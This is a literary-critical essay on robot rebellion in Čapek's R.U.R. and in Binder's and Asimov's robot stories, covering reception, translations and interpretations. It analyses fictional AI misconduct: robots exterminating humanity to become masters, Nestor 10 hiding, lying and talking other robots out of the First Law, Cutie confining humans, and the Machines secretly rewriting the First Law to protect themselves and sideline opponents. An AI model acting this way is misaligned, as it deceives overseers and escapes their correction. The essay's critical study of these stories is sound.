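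This narrative device also makes the revolt easier to accept. The robots are already at the railing, so the characters in the room ask only who caused the revolt, not whether artificial workers could come to hate their makers. A spectator who takes sides on that question has already accepted that such hatred is possible.

The characters who debate why the robots revolted may be to blame themselves, and they hear no evidence from the robots. Almost every theory therefore concerns something that people did wrong. Only Hallemeier says that nobody is to blame except the robots, and Alquist immediately contradicts him.

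### What the robots say afterwards

The robots give their reasons in the epilogue, a year after they have killed everyone but Alquist. They need him to rediscover the formula, and he asks why they destroyed mankind. Radius says they had learnt everything and could do everything, so "It had to be." Another says they had to become the masters. Radius made the same argument to Helena, and again it doesn't explain why robots who don't need a master have to become masters themselves.

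Radius then gives a new reason: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Helena had given him a library for that purpose. If he means it, the robots did become more like people, as she had wished, but by copying what people had done, which she hadn't foreseen. It would also explain why he wanted to rule people he considered useless, if he thought ruling others was what human beings did. But he gives this reason only after the revolt, and on the morning it happened he spoke of strength and skill.

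The robots have also kept working, and have carried the aim they were given as far as it can go. They have dug a billion tons of coal, run nine million spindles day and night and filled all their space with goods. When Alquist asks "For whom?", they reply that they thought they were working for future generations, but there won't be any.

Alquist also repeats Gall's experiment without intending to. The robots demand that he dissect living robots to find out how they work, and he tells Radius to go first. Across the 1923 text, the stamping mill or the knife threatens several robots, and their answers change:

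| When | Robot | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First act | Sulla, told that she will be cut open | Would allow it |
| First act | Marius, asked about Sulla | Cannot tell whether he would be sorry |
| Second act | Radius, threatened by Gall | Trembles, then relaxes when Gall takes it back |
| Epilogue | Radius, chosen by Alquist | "Why should I be chosen?", then agrees |
| Epilogue | Primus and the robot Helena, when Alquist threatens one of them | Each offers to die in the other's place |

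Primus, a young robot, warns that he will kill Alquist to protect the robot Helena. He openly defies a human, as Radius did, but he wants only to be left alone with her, and Alquist lets them go. Gall made Helena, and Primus says he was made on the same day, so he may well be another of the altered robots. If so, the alteration gave robots the capacity to want things without determining what they would want.

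## What Čapek meant by the revolt, and how audiences read it

The characters in *R.U.R.* argue about why the robots revolt without settling it. Audiences also disagreed about how to interpret the robots. Some New York critics saw them as Bolsheviks, union journalists saw them as union members, and by the 1930s most people pictured a robot as a metal machine. Čapek tried to correct the public in 1923 and again in 1935, with little success.

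### The reply of 1923

When the play came to London, George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of it. According to Seton Hill University, Čapek felt that they and other critics focused too much on the robots. In July 1923 he answered in the Saturday Review that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes Čapek's explanation of the two inventors. He said old Rossum represents the materialism of the nineteenth century, while young Rossum is the modern scientist, who treats experiment as the way to industrial production. Čapek added that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", and called this the comedy of science. People can lose control of a product whether or not it wants anything, so the remark fits both Busman, who blames the revolt on the number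 of orders, and Gall, who blames it on his own alteration of the robots.

Čapek also held that each of his characters is partly right, which fits his philosophy. The Czech novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek’s Modern Apocalypse*, says Čapek was drawn to the American pragmatists because they respected every individual's truth. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You’re Not a Robot*, likewise finds that the play lets different characters explain the world without privileging any of them.

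This even-handedness makes more sense for the moral dispute than for the causal one. Domin can be right that drudgery degrades people while Alquist is right that work gives their lives shape. But Gall's alteration either set off the revolt or did not, and Čapek's reply doesn't settle which. Klíma doubts that Čapek's sympathies were so evenly divided. In his reading, people like Domin ruin the world, and Čapek sides with Alquist, who would rather lay one brick than make grand plans.

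### Cogwheels and chemistry

By 1935 Čapek had read about steel robots that told the time and flew aeroplanes, and about a Moscow film in which robots driven by electromagnetic waves trample the world. He protested on 9 June that year in a column for *Lidové noviny*, which Science Fiction Studies printed in English in 1996 as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He refused all responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that "life, love, or rebellion could ever awaken in their cogwheels". He said he would consider such a vision either a gross overvaluation of mechanics or an insult to life.

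Čapek says his own robots came from chemistry. He had been thinking of enzymes, hormones and emulsions that behave in some ways like living matter. He respected life too much to have his characters produce a living cell in a test tube, so he invented a different substance in which life might have developed if it had taken another path. The robots' life is complete only when they acquire souls, which he admits takes "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism".

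This is good evidence of what Čapek thought in 1935, but he drew the line less sharply in 1920. Bolton points out that six months before the play appeared, Čapek reviewed a book on work and, summarising its argument, called machines "slaves of iron". In a letter to Olga Scheinpflugová, the actress he later married, he called the robots "dull mechanisms", at least in the English translation quoted in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012).

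Čapek also gives no argument in the column that a machine could not rebel. He calls the idea an insult to life, which means only that he finds it distasteful. Gall altered only how the robots' bodies react, and Čapek does not say why a brass body that reacted the same way would be different. His answer would presumably be that life is a mystery and a mechanism cannot carry it. That belief is sincere, but he calls himself a scientific layman in the same column, and his authority over what he meant by his robots did not extend to what engineers might one day build.

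### What is left of the warning

Čapek called *R.U.R.* a warning in the letter to Scheinpflugová, but if no machine can rebel, the warning cannot be that machines will. He worried that somebody might lead "the ignorant mass man against the world and God" as easily as he had led his robots across the stage. The danger he describes is a crowd that follows orders, much as the millions of unaltered robots do.

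In 1935 he named another target, "the mechanical superstition of our times". Klíma quotes an article, "Rule by Machines", that explains what he meant. Čapek says there that man and machine are not in conflict. His complaint is that people have made machines their standard for human society, and count cars and telephones when they want to measure progress. Young Rossum applies this standard when he designs the robots, and the robots later apply it to people. George Orwell read the ending in much the same spirit. In a passage that The Orwell Society reprints, he recalls the robots killing the last human being and announcing that they will build many houses, just for the sake of building houses. (He had forgotten that Alquist survives.)

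The play's account of losing control also holds if we accept Čapek's denial. Shareholders and governments would still demand more robots if every one were as placid as Sulla, much as Butler's buyers kept ordering engines that had no desires. Čapek rejected the idea that a metal machine could share Radius's wish to rule, so people who cite the play as a prophecy that machines will hate us are contradicting him.

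### The English version without Damon

English-speaking audiences of the 1920s knew the play from the version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair. Bolton calls its changes "drastic and unacceptable" because it leaves out characters and avoids references to sex and violence. The most serious omission is Damon, one of the robots' two leaders.

In *The Phenomenology of Robots*, Kinyon (1999) follows Damon through the Czech text. Damon enters after the massacre, speaking for the robots' government, and orders Alquist to experiment on living robots. Alquist protests that he has never killed anyone, is too old and cannot hold a scalpel, and that his eyes fill with tears. Damon only repeats the order, so Alquist chooses Damon for the experiment. "Me? Why me exactly?" Damon asks, and then agrees to go. On the table he stammers that he is alive and that it is better to live, and he dies saying that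 he wants to live.

In the 1923 English version, Radius speaks some of these lines, including the question about why he should be the one. The English Radius therefore combines a robot who wants to rule people with one who offers his body so that other robots can continue. He is more generous and harder to understand than the Czech Radius.

The cut also removed the play's clearest example of a robot coming to want something for himself. When Damon gives the order, he already wants the robots to survive, an aim no human gave him. Under the knife, he discovers that he also wants to survive himself, and the two aims conflict. Kinyon sees this as Čapek's criticism of Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Damon lays down such a rule and then, for a moment, wants an exception. The reading is plausible, since Čapek made fun of Kant's idea of duty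 elsewhere. But Damon does go to the table, and according to Seton Hill University, he orders Alquist to continue even as he screams.

Selver and Playfair also cut Alquist's last speech. Their version ends when he sends away the two young lovers, Primus and the robot Helena, with the names Adam and Eve. In the Czech, he then recites the verses from Genesis where God tells the first couple to fill the earth and rule over every living thing. This is an uneasy blessing after a revolt over who should be master. Čapek was uneasy about it too, and told Scheinpflugová that he had searched for a reconciliation almost *křečovitě*, "convulsively", a word from the same root as the Czech for "robot's cramp".

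Claudia Novack-Jones restored Damon and the speech in her English translation, published in a 1990 anthology. Štěpán Šimek's 2024 translation, which Issues in Science and Technology calls "unexpurgated", also has the full text. It opens *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*, a volume that the chemical engineer Jitka Čejková edited for MIT Press. Bolton thinks the book should have mentioned Novack-Jones, and he notes that only one of its twenty essays discusses Damon. Šimek describes the robots' movements as "choppy" in his stage directions, but Bolton prefers "brusque" because "choppy" suggests clockwork.

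### The robot who says "I"

Radius never gives a good reason for wanting to be a master. Kinyon finds the missing motive in Hegel's account of master and slave, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To become fully conscious of itself, a being needs another conscious being to recognise it.
2. Two such beings fight for recognition. The one who will risk death for it becomes the master, and the other becomes the slave.
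3. The master comes to depend on what the slave makes, while the slave gains independence by working.
4. Killing the opponent defeats the purpose of the fight, because the dead cannot recognise anybody.

Radius fits this scheme quite well. He tells Helena to send him to the stamping mill, so he accepts the risk of death. He states the third step directly when he says that robots do everything and people only give orders. Then the robots kill nearly everyone, and he has no people left to rule. On this view he wants mastery for status, so it does not matter that he has no use for human servants.

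Kinyon's best evidence is grammatical. Czech verb endings show who is speaking, so a speaker can leave out *já*, the word for "I". Radius leaves it out when he says that he wants no master (*Nechci žádného pána*) and that he wants to be master of others (*Chci být pánem jiných*). When Helena suggests putting him in charge of many robots, he replies, "*Já chci být pánem lidí*" ("I want to be master of people"). Kinyon takes this first *já* as the moment Radius becomes aware of himself as a separate being. English requires "I" in all three sentences, so an ordinary English translation can't show the change.

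The change is real and comes at the right moment, but it is better evidence of pride than of awakening. Radius could evidently refer to himself already, since he had used another form of the same pronoun, *mne* ("me"), when he asked for the stamping mill. Czech speakers often add *já* simply for emphasis, and Radius adds it here to emphasize himself.

In Kinyon's reading, Radius is also fearless. The Czech scene she quotes lacks Gall's threat, which makes Radius tremble in the 1923 English version. English audiences saw a robot who feared for himself, which is harder to reconcile with Hegel's master.

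Kinyon is less convincing when she extends her account of Radius to the whole revolt. She treats the robots' manifesto as his propaganda, and his talk of what robots do as a cover for his will to power. For comparison, she cites Čapek's 1924 essay on why he was not a communist, in which he says that communism offers power (*moc*) where people need help (*pomoc*). But she quotes nothing to show that Radius wrote the manifesto. The robots first organised at Le Havre, which points to Damon rather than Radius, who was on the island. Bolton calls Damon the key leader of the revolt. If he is right, the revolt owed a great deal to a robot who, by Kinyon's own account, believed in sacrifice for the group.

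### Reds, unions and robots

The Theatre Guild opened *R.U.R.* in New York in October 1922 and gave more than 180 performances. Higbie, a labour historian, compares mainstream reviews of the play with coverage in the labour press and finds that responses divided largely by class.

John Corbin of the New York Times compared the play to a bestseller of that year, Lothrop Stoddard's *The Revolt Against Civilization*, which blamed revolutions on people it considered inferior. Corbin wrote that the enemy was "not the machine, but the mechanized human being". William Perlman, a reader in Brooklyn, blamed philanthropy. He complained that employers told workers not to think and then built libraries that made them want better things. On this view, Helena had made the same mistake when she put Radius in charge of a library. Another critic, Robert Allerton Parker, who was alarmed by how fast real workers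 multiplied, saw the robots as a good symbol of the proletariat but could not believe that they were unable to reproduce.

The labour press was more sympathetic to the robots. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, interpreted the "people" the robots kill as the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal cheerfully reported that the robots "rebelled, formed a union, took over the world". *Labor Age* magazine called the play an effective warning to capitalism but said it gave a weak answer to how workers should rule after they win.

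In London, The Spectator (1923) read the revolt less politically. It traced the disaster to the pain nerves Gall gave the robots, which it took to be the start of their consciousness.

### From fists to rivets

Higbie argues that the robot then changed from a rebellious worker into a machine that takes workers' jobs. Čapek's stage directions dress the robots in linen blouses with a brass number on the chest. Posters, costumes and photographs show how designers departed from this:

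| Year | Production or object | How the robots look |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Theatre Guild poster, New York | Clenched fists and forearms in front of a modern city |
| 1922–23 | New York and Chicago productions | Grey tops, black trousers and angular haircuts |
| 1929 | New York production | Rivet-like buttons and riveted helmets |
| 1929 | "Eric Robot", a British showman's automaton | A metal body with "R.U.R." across the chest |
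| 1938 | BBC television production | Angular metallic helmets and shoulder pads |

The meaning of "robot" also changed. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians ran advertisements against a robot that represented recorded music in cinemas. Two years later the New York Times wrote that the word had first meant men reduced to machines but now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

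There is good evidence that more people came to see the robot as mechanical, though some did from the start. Heywood Broun's *In the New York Theaters* (1922), published in the Kansas City Star within a week of the New York premiere, called a robot "a mechanical man" and said the play concerned "the relation of man and machinery".

The cause of the change is less certain. Higbie points to mass unemployment, which fits the musicians' campaign. He also says that labour writers refuted the picture of workers as a mindless mass, and that capital had the power to make people forget that workers might revolt. These last two explanations are in tension, and a riveted helmet is consistent with both. Čapek wrote in 1935 that the world "believes in machines more than it believes in life". Fascination and fear probably both contributed. In 1939, after a decade of high unemployment, visitors to the New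 York World's Fair could watch a Westinghouse robot smoke a cigarette.

### One ambitious robot or a workers' revolt

Kinyon and Higbie mostly answer different questions, since she interprets the Czech text and he studies how American audiences understood the English one. But they disagree about whose revolt it is. For Higbie, the robots of the 1920s stand for workers who act together, and labour readers saw in them a justified "spirit of rebellion". Kinyon describes a leader who uses the workers' cause to advance himself. Her reading is close to that of Corbin, who also saw a desire for sheer mastery in the robots, though she does not share his contempt for workers.

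Damon is the best argument for a collective revolt, because he acts for the robots as a group and dies for them. The union journalists reached that reading from a script that left him out. Higbie bases his analysis on the same script, so he can show that many people saw a workers' revolt on stage, but not that Čapek wrote one. Kinyon's grammatical evidence is about what Čapek wrote, and it can't show how audiences read the play, since nobody at the Theatre Guild could have heard Radius add the word *já*.

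Higbie notes that Czech theatres in Chicago staged the play that same October. A local Czech newspaper reported that the audience sat breathless, in almost deathly silence, until five past midnight.

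## Adam Link and Asimov's Three Laws (1939–1950)

In January 1939 the American science fiction magazine *Amazing Stories* published a story about Adam Link, a metal robot who wants to serve his maker but whom everybody mistakes for his maker's murderer. That June Isaac Asimov, a nineteen-year-old New Yorker, began a story about a robot nursemaid. Both stories departed from a plot that magazine readers knew well, in which robots turn against their makers.

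### The menace in the magazines

Asimov described that plot several times. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), he divides the robot stories of his youth into two classes. The larger was "Robot-as-Menace", a mixture of "clank-clank", "aarghh" and remarks about things man was not meant to know. The much smaller was "Robot-as-Pathos", in which cruel people mistreated lovable robots. In a 1964 introduction, he summed up the menace plot in one line, which he repeated three times: "Robots were created and destroyed their creator". The *Frankenstein Monster* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes this passage.

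S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" appeared in *Weird Tales* in 1929. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, machines no longer need people to service them, start to design their own offspring, and replace humanity as the next stage of evolution. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), two explorers find robots from another world living in caverns under the Earth. The robots are amused that people consider themselves the masters of machines. "Machine gets fed and tended under that belief!" one remarks, making the same argument Butler made about stokers.

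Neither plot depends on a robot's hatred, and other stories portrayed machines as friendlier still. In "The Last Evolution" (1932) by John W. Campbell, who later edited Asimov's robot stories for the magazine *Astounding*, people and machines live together in peace until invaders from another solar system wipe out the people. So the magazines were more varied than Asimov remembered. But Taylor and Dorin were looking for machines that reproduce and evolve, so their search would miss most examples of the kind of story Asimov remembered.

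### A robot accused of murder

"I, Robot" is a story by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, under the pen name Eando Binder. The literary scholar Roslynn Haynes summarises it in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*. Dr. Charles Link builds and educates Adam Link, a self-aware robot who wants a human master to serve. When Dr. Link dies in an accident, people blame Adam, and armed men hunt him. He fights back at first. Then he finds and reads a copy of *Frankenstein* and understands why everyone is afraid of him. He gives up revenge, writes his confession and prepares to destroy himself.

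(The roboticist Robin Murphy, in Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), adds that the police kill Adam's dog, and she has him find the novel in jail. She also recommends a later book in which Binder joined the Adam Link stories together, and that may be why the two summaries differ.)

Like the narrator of "Moxon's Master", the people who hunt Adam see a dead inventor and a powerful machine and guess at the machine's motive. But Adam narrates Binder's story, so readers learn that the guess is wrong.

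A confession suits this purpose because Adam can write for himself, whereas Shelley's creature needed two go-betweens. He also expects to be gone when anyone reads it, so he has little to gain by lying. Still, readers have only his word that Dr. Link's death was an accident, and a guilty robot who cared about his reputation could have written the same pages. Readers believe Adam mostly because they are used to trusting a narrator until something in the story contradicts him.

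If Adam is truthful, he has no agenda of his own, because everything he wants would have pleased his maker. The conflict comes from what people expect of a robot, which is based partly on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, or what they remember of it. Adam most resembles Shelley's creature when he briefly turns violent. He then has an advantage over the creature, because he can read its story and see how it ended.

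Asimov freely admitted the influence. In a passage quoted by Haynes, he says that Binder's story "certainly caught my attention" and that he began "Robbie", his first robot story, two months after reading it. He began "Robbie" on 10 June 1939, so he must have read Binder's story some months after it reached the newsstands, which he dates to late 1938. In 1950 his publisher called his collected robot stories *I, Robot*, over his objections. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls his claim to have pioneered the friendly robot "a trifle disingenuous", since Binder and several others did so earlier. The criticism is fair to his 1964 introduction, but in 1982 he named Binder's story as one of two that had particularly impressed him.

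### Tools with safeguards

Adam Link is harmless because of his character and his upbringing, which is no reason to trust the next robot. Asimov wanted a reason that would cover every robot a factory turned out. Asimov, in *Robot Dreams*, a later collection, recalls that he pictured robots from the first as machines that engineers had built carefully, "with inherent safeguards". These are the Three Laws of Robotics. He set them out in "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*, where he also believed he was the first person to use the word "robotics" in print. In order of priority, they are:

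1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The idea is that a robot is a tool, and people make tools safe. Staircases can be deadly without any malice, and builders make them safer by adding banisters. If engineers treat robots the same way, a robot that destroys its creator is the result of bad engineering, and there is no reason to expect that every time someone builds a robot.

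In "Robbie", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), George Weston defends the mute robot he bought to look after his daughter. His wife worries that "some little jigger will come loose" and send it berserk. Weston tells her that Robbie is more trustworthy than a human nursemaid, because his makers built him for one purpose and he can't help being faithful and kind. He adds that a robot would stop working long before it was damaged enough to alter the First Law, and calls it a mathematical impossibility for a robot to harm a human being.

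Weston's point about damage is the better one because it answers his wife's fear of a breakdown, like the one in which a golem fell on its owner. A machine that stops when its safeguard starts to fail would remove that danger. But Weston has only the manufacturer's word that Robbie would stop. He shivers as he says it, and he has an engineer overhaul Robbie twice a year, which would be unnecessary if he really believed in the mathematics. Asimov also invented that mathematics. It belongs to the "positronic brain", a globe of platinum and iridium that no one has built, so the stories can show only what would follow if such a guarantee existed.

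Barthelmess and Furbach object that if makers have to install the Laws to protect people, then robots must be dangerous in general. They point out that modern cars brake for obstacles and hold their lanes without being programmed with the Three Laws, because safety is part of what each function does. The objection is too quick, since a safeguard may be needed only because accidents happen, as with a banister. It would be much stronger if robots wanted to do harm and the Laws held them back, but Asimov's own characters disagree about whether this is so.

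Asimov first called the fear of robots the "Frankenstein Complex" in "Little Lost Robot", in the March 1947 *Astounding* (p. 116, according to Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*). Murphy says that he coined the term in response to Binder, but Binder's story appeared eight years earlier, so it can hardly have been the immediate cause. Peter Bogert, a mathematician at the company that makes the robots, uses the phrase to belittle Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, who is worried about a missing robot. He immediately concedes that her fear "has a certain justification—hence the First Law in the first place". Asimov later used the term for a prejudice that he scorned, but in this story Bogert, who turns out to be too complacent, applies it to the person who knows most about robots.

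### "Runaround": a weak order and a strong instinct

The heroes of "Runaround", Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, test new robots under working conditions. On Mercury, the photocell banks that protect their station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy is still circling the pool. When the men get close enough to call him, he staggers about and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

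Powell works out the reason in the shade of a cliff. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so his makers strengthened the Third Law in him. Donovan gave the order casually, which made the pull of the Second Law weak. And there is volcanic gas at the pool, including carbon monoxide, which eats away iron. Call the strength of the order O. Call the strength of self-preservation S(d), where d is Speedy's distance from the pool. O is the same everywhere, while S(d) grows as he gets nearer to the gas:

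- Far from the pool, O > S(d), and he goes forward.
- Close to the pool, S(d) > O, and he turns back.
- At one distance in between, O = S(d), and there he stays. The points at that distance form a circle.

In an ordinary robot given a firm order, the drive to obey would exceed the drive for self-preservation all the way to the selenium. Donovan suggests increasing the danger to drive Speedy out of his circle, so the men have the two much older robots they are riding throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy backs away but returns when the gas drifts off, because changing the strength of his self-preservation drive only moves the circle. Powell finally walks out into the sunlight, which his suit can withstand for twenty minutes, and calls that he is dying. The First Law now applies and outweighs both other drives, so Speedy comes to his senses and carries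 Powell into the shade. Donovan then sends him to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he returns in forty-two minutes.

Read literally, the Laws rank any order, however casual, strictly above self-preservation, so Speedy should have walked straight into the gas. He had the right rules in the right order, but he failed because his engineers had built the ranking out of quantities, and one of those quantities was too small.

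The First Law would have made Speedy bring back the selenium hours earlier if he had known that the two men would burn to death without it, but Donovan had told him only that they needed some. A robot can act only on the dangers it knows about, so the First Law, though the strongest of the three, had no effect until Powell put himself in danger where Speedy could see him.

Nobody in the story has ill will. Donovan gives an order without stressing its importance, much like the apprentice in Goethe's poem, who never said when to stop. Asimov also pokes fun at safeguards meant to please the public. The old robots were built when their makers were trying to prevent a ban, so they call every man "Master" and will not move without a rider. When Powell is in danger, one of them comes to rescue him without a rider, apologising and ignoring his orders to stay away.

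### "Reason": a robot that doesn't believe in people

Astounding Science-Fiction (1941) printed "Reason" in its April issue, with a line on the contents page saying that the robot's standards of proof "very reasonably, made the men inferior beings". Powell and Donovan are now on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth and other planets. They have assembled a robot, QT-1 or Cutie, who is to run the station without human help. A week after they switched him on, he tells them that he can't accept their account of where he came from. He argues as follows:

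1. He exists, because he thinks.
2. Something must have caused him to exist.
3. No being can make another being superior to itself.
4. He is superior to Powell and Donovan, who are soft, run on sandwiches and lose consciousness at regular intervals.
5. So they did not make him.
6. His maker must be more powerful than he is. Everyone on the station serves its Energy Converter, so the Converter is the maker.

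He calls the Converter "the Master" and converts the other robots, who then confine the two men to their quarters.

Cutie's conclusion depends on the third step, which he considers self-evident and never defends. Powell and Donovan challenge the conclusion with evidence instead of disputing that step. They build a robot in front of him, and he says that they only put together parts that the Master had made. They refer him to the library, and he says that the Master supplied the books for minds that can't reason. Powell eventually realizes that a person can prove anything by logic if he picks the right postulates, and that no observation will make him give them up.

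An electron storm then threatens the beam to Earth. If it drifts out of focus by a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, it will burn hundreds of square miles. Cutie, at the controls, holds it to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. He doesn't know he has protected anybody, and says he only kept the dials at equilibrium, as the Master wished. Powell is delighted. In the 1950 text he explains that Cutie has been following the Laws. Cutie disobeyed orders because the First Law outranks the Second, and he kept the men out of the control room because he could hold the beam steadier than they could. Donovan still dislikes leaving the station to a robot that doesn't believe in Earth, but Powell asks what difference Cutie's beliefs make.

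Powell's explanation fits badly with "Runaround", where the First Law took effect only once Speedy could see the danger. Cutie denies that there are any people at the other end of the beam. Powell says that Cutie protects humans "whether he knows it or not", but then it is unclear what in Cutie's mind the Law is acting on. A simpler explanation is that human engineers designed the dials, and level dials mean a safe beam, so a robot that worships level dials will keep the beam safe as long as the dials are accurate.

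The two explanations predict different behaviour in a case the story never presents. If the receiving station on Earth caught fire and someone radioed Cutie to shut off the beam, a robot under the First Law would obey, but a robot devoted to the Master would dismiss the message as another human delusion and keep the beam running. Powell's single good result fits both explanations, and if he had been wrong about the storm, he would have learned it only after the beam had done damage on Earth. He still proposes sending new QT robots to learn the faith from Cutie before they take over other stations.

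Cutie does have an aim that no human gave him, which is to serve the Master, and he locks up two people to pursue it. His aim does no harm because his religion happens to require the work he was built for.

### "Little Lost Robot": half of the First Law

At Hyper Base, a group of research stations among the asteroids, physicists often have to spend short periods in weak gamma radiation. It does them no harm, but ordinary robots can't be sure of that, so they keep rushing in to save the men, and the stronger fields destroy the robots' brains. The government therefore has the company make a few Nestor robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm. Susan Calvin learns of this only when one of them, Nestor 10, disappears. An irritated physicist had cursed him at length and told him to go lose himself. He has obeyed by hiding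 among sixty-two identical-looking ordinary robots, and all sixty-three deny being him.

Calvin recommends destroying the lot. At thirty thousand dollars each, this would cost nearly $1.9 million, and Bogert refuses. He challenges her to name one way in which a robot that may not harm people could harm someone. She answers with a falling weight:

1. The robot holds a heavy weight above a man and lets go. It knows that it is fast and strong enough to snatch the weight back in time, so letting go does not harm him.
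2. Once the weight has left its fingers, the robot is no longer doing anything to the man. Gravity is.
3. The robot changes its mind and does not catch the weight.
4. This is inaction, which the shortened Law permits. The man dies, and the robot has broken no rule.

Bogert calls this a stretch of imagination. The trick works only if the robot really changes its mind in step 3, while the weight is falling, or if the rule judges each act separately and ignores the plan behind it. Otherwise, a robot that meant all along to let the weight fall could not honestly tell itself in step 1 that letting go was harmless. The full First Law prevents the harm in both cases, because it forbids the robot to stand by in step 3. The clause the engineers cut, which they thought was there to make robots rescue people, also stopped robots from doing harm in two stages.

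The argument shows what a modified robot could do without breaking its rule, and Calvin also has a theory about why it would want to. She tells Bogert that all normal life, "consciously or otherwise, resents domination", especially by an inferior. Robots are physically, and to some extent mentally, superior to people, and only the First Law makes them submit. Without it, she says, the first order anyone gave a robot would get that person killed.

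Calvin's speech is hard to reconcile with Asimov's account of robots as tools with safeguards. A staircase without a banister does not try to throw anyone off. If Calvin is right, a robot is more like a prisoner, restrained by the First Law and resentful of serving less capable people. Radius had made the same complaint in *R.U.R.* Weston thought that robots were kind because they were built that way, though he and Calvin were describing the same company's robots.

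Calvin tries to expose Nestor 10 with three experiments. Each time, a weight falls towards someone in a chair, and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment.

| What lies between the robots and the chair | What should give Nestor 10 away | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A slow start, since no Law forces him to move | All sixty-three jump forward, ten times running |
| Cables that the robots believe will kill them | He alone stays seated | All sixty-three stay seated |
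| Infrared rays, which the robots have heard are deadly gamma rays | He alone knows that they are harmless | One robot takes two steps |

The middle result is the most disturbing thing in the story. Sixty-two of those robots have the complete First Law, yet they sit and watch a weight fall towards a man. They explain afterwards that they would gladly die for a master, but a robot that died on the way could not save him, and some other master might later need its help. Nestor 10 had persuaded them of this the night before, without any rewiring, by using the purpose of the Law to argue against its plain instruction. Even the full wording therefore does not make a robot safe from a clever argument.

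The third test works because the Nestors at Hyper Base have learned physics there, while ordinary ones can detect radiation but can't tell one kind from another. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared, starts forward as he expects the others to, and remembers too late that they don't know what he knows. Calvin calls him out, and he lays hands on her, muttering that he must not be found and that he is powerful and intelligent, until a burst of gamma rays stops him.

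Bogert and Calvin explain this behaviour differently. Bogert thinks Nestor 10 is carrying out an order that an authorised person gave with the greatest possible urgency, and he admires the robot's ingenuity. On this reading, Nestor 10 has taken an aim he was given too far, which explains the hiding, the lies and the fresh scratches on the lock of the robots' compartment. Calvin thinks that resentment has taken over, and that Nestor 10 now needs to outwit humans to prove his superiority. His boasting supports her view, but the order could also explain the attack. If the Laws vary in strength, as in "Runaround", a very forceful order to get lost might outweigh a weakened First Law, and Calvin has just found him. Calvin has the other modified Nestors destroyed, even though Bogert had interviewed them and found them friendlier than normal. They had the same shortened First Law, but nobody had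 cursed at them and told them to get lost, which suggests that the shortened Law was not enough by itself to cause Nestor 10's behaviour.

### What a puzzle story takes for granted

In these stories, a robot misbehaves, and two or three experts have to work out which combination of Laws, orders and circumstances caused the behavior. As Haynes says in Literary Hub, the stories' interest lies in logic and rules, and the fault nearly always turns out to be a person's failure to perceive or reason correctly.

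The puzzle form supports Asimov's case. To solve the puzzle, a reader has to assume that the Laws hold, just as a reader of detective stories assumes that the murderer is not a ghost. Explaining a robot's behaviour as hatred of humans would break the rules of the form. In "Catch That Rabbit", another story in the book, a mining robot goes wrong only when no one is watching. Donovan says this is sinister, and Powell replies, "You've been reading adventure novels." Such behaviour would alarm anyone in real life, but a sensible reader of the story looks for the mechanism behind it. Čapek's siege scene had instead led its audience to take the robots' hatred for granted.

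The solution also arrives before anyone dies, which makes the Laws seem more reliable than the plots show them to be. Powell's gamble in the sunlight could have failed, and the two men had no part in saving the beam. The reporter who collected the stories got most of them from Calvin, a biased witness who tells him at the start that robots are "a cleaner, better breed than we are". He admits to dramatising what she told him and adding the conversation.

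### "The Evitable Conflict": the Machines rewrite the rule

In all these stories the Laws leave a word unexplained, which is "harm". A mind-reading robot in "Liar!" decides that disappointment is harm and tells everyone, Calvin included, what they want to hear. "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in the book, applies the question to the whole world. Four giant computers, the Machines, now direct its economy, and they obey the First Law. They ought to make no mistakes. But a canal is behind schedule, a steel company has produced too much, and a few people have lost their jobs. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks Calvin what is wrong. (Many people suspect that he is a robot himself, and Calvin has said that she can't tell a robot from the very best of humans by its conduct.)

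Byerley suspects sabotage, because some of the officials involved belong to an anti-Machine movement and may be ignoring the Machines' instructions. Calvin replies that the Machines would notice this and allow for it in their next instructions, so any error that persists must be intentional. These errors ease the Machines' opponents out of important posts. She concludes that the Machines have extended the First Law from a human being to humanity. Humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they protect themselves first, doing as little harm as they can to the few people in the way. They keep this secret because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

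Calvin's theory fits the facts, but it would fit almost any facts. Even if the economy falters, she can say the Machines are looking after humanity in a way that humans can't follow, just as she can when it runs smoothly. The Machines won't confirm the theory, and Calvin says only they can know what humanity's ultimate good is. Asimov had used a similar idea as a joke in "Reason", where Cutie said the Master's purposes were not for robots to probe.

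If she is right, the Machines are still pursuing the aim that people gave them, but they are following a version of the Law that nobody approved. The original Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, and a man who loses his career because of a Machine's deliberate error has arguably been injured. The new version allows this if enough other people benefit, which is the same reasoning Victor Frankenstein used to defend himself on his deathbed.

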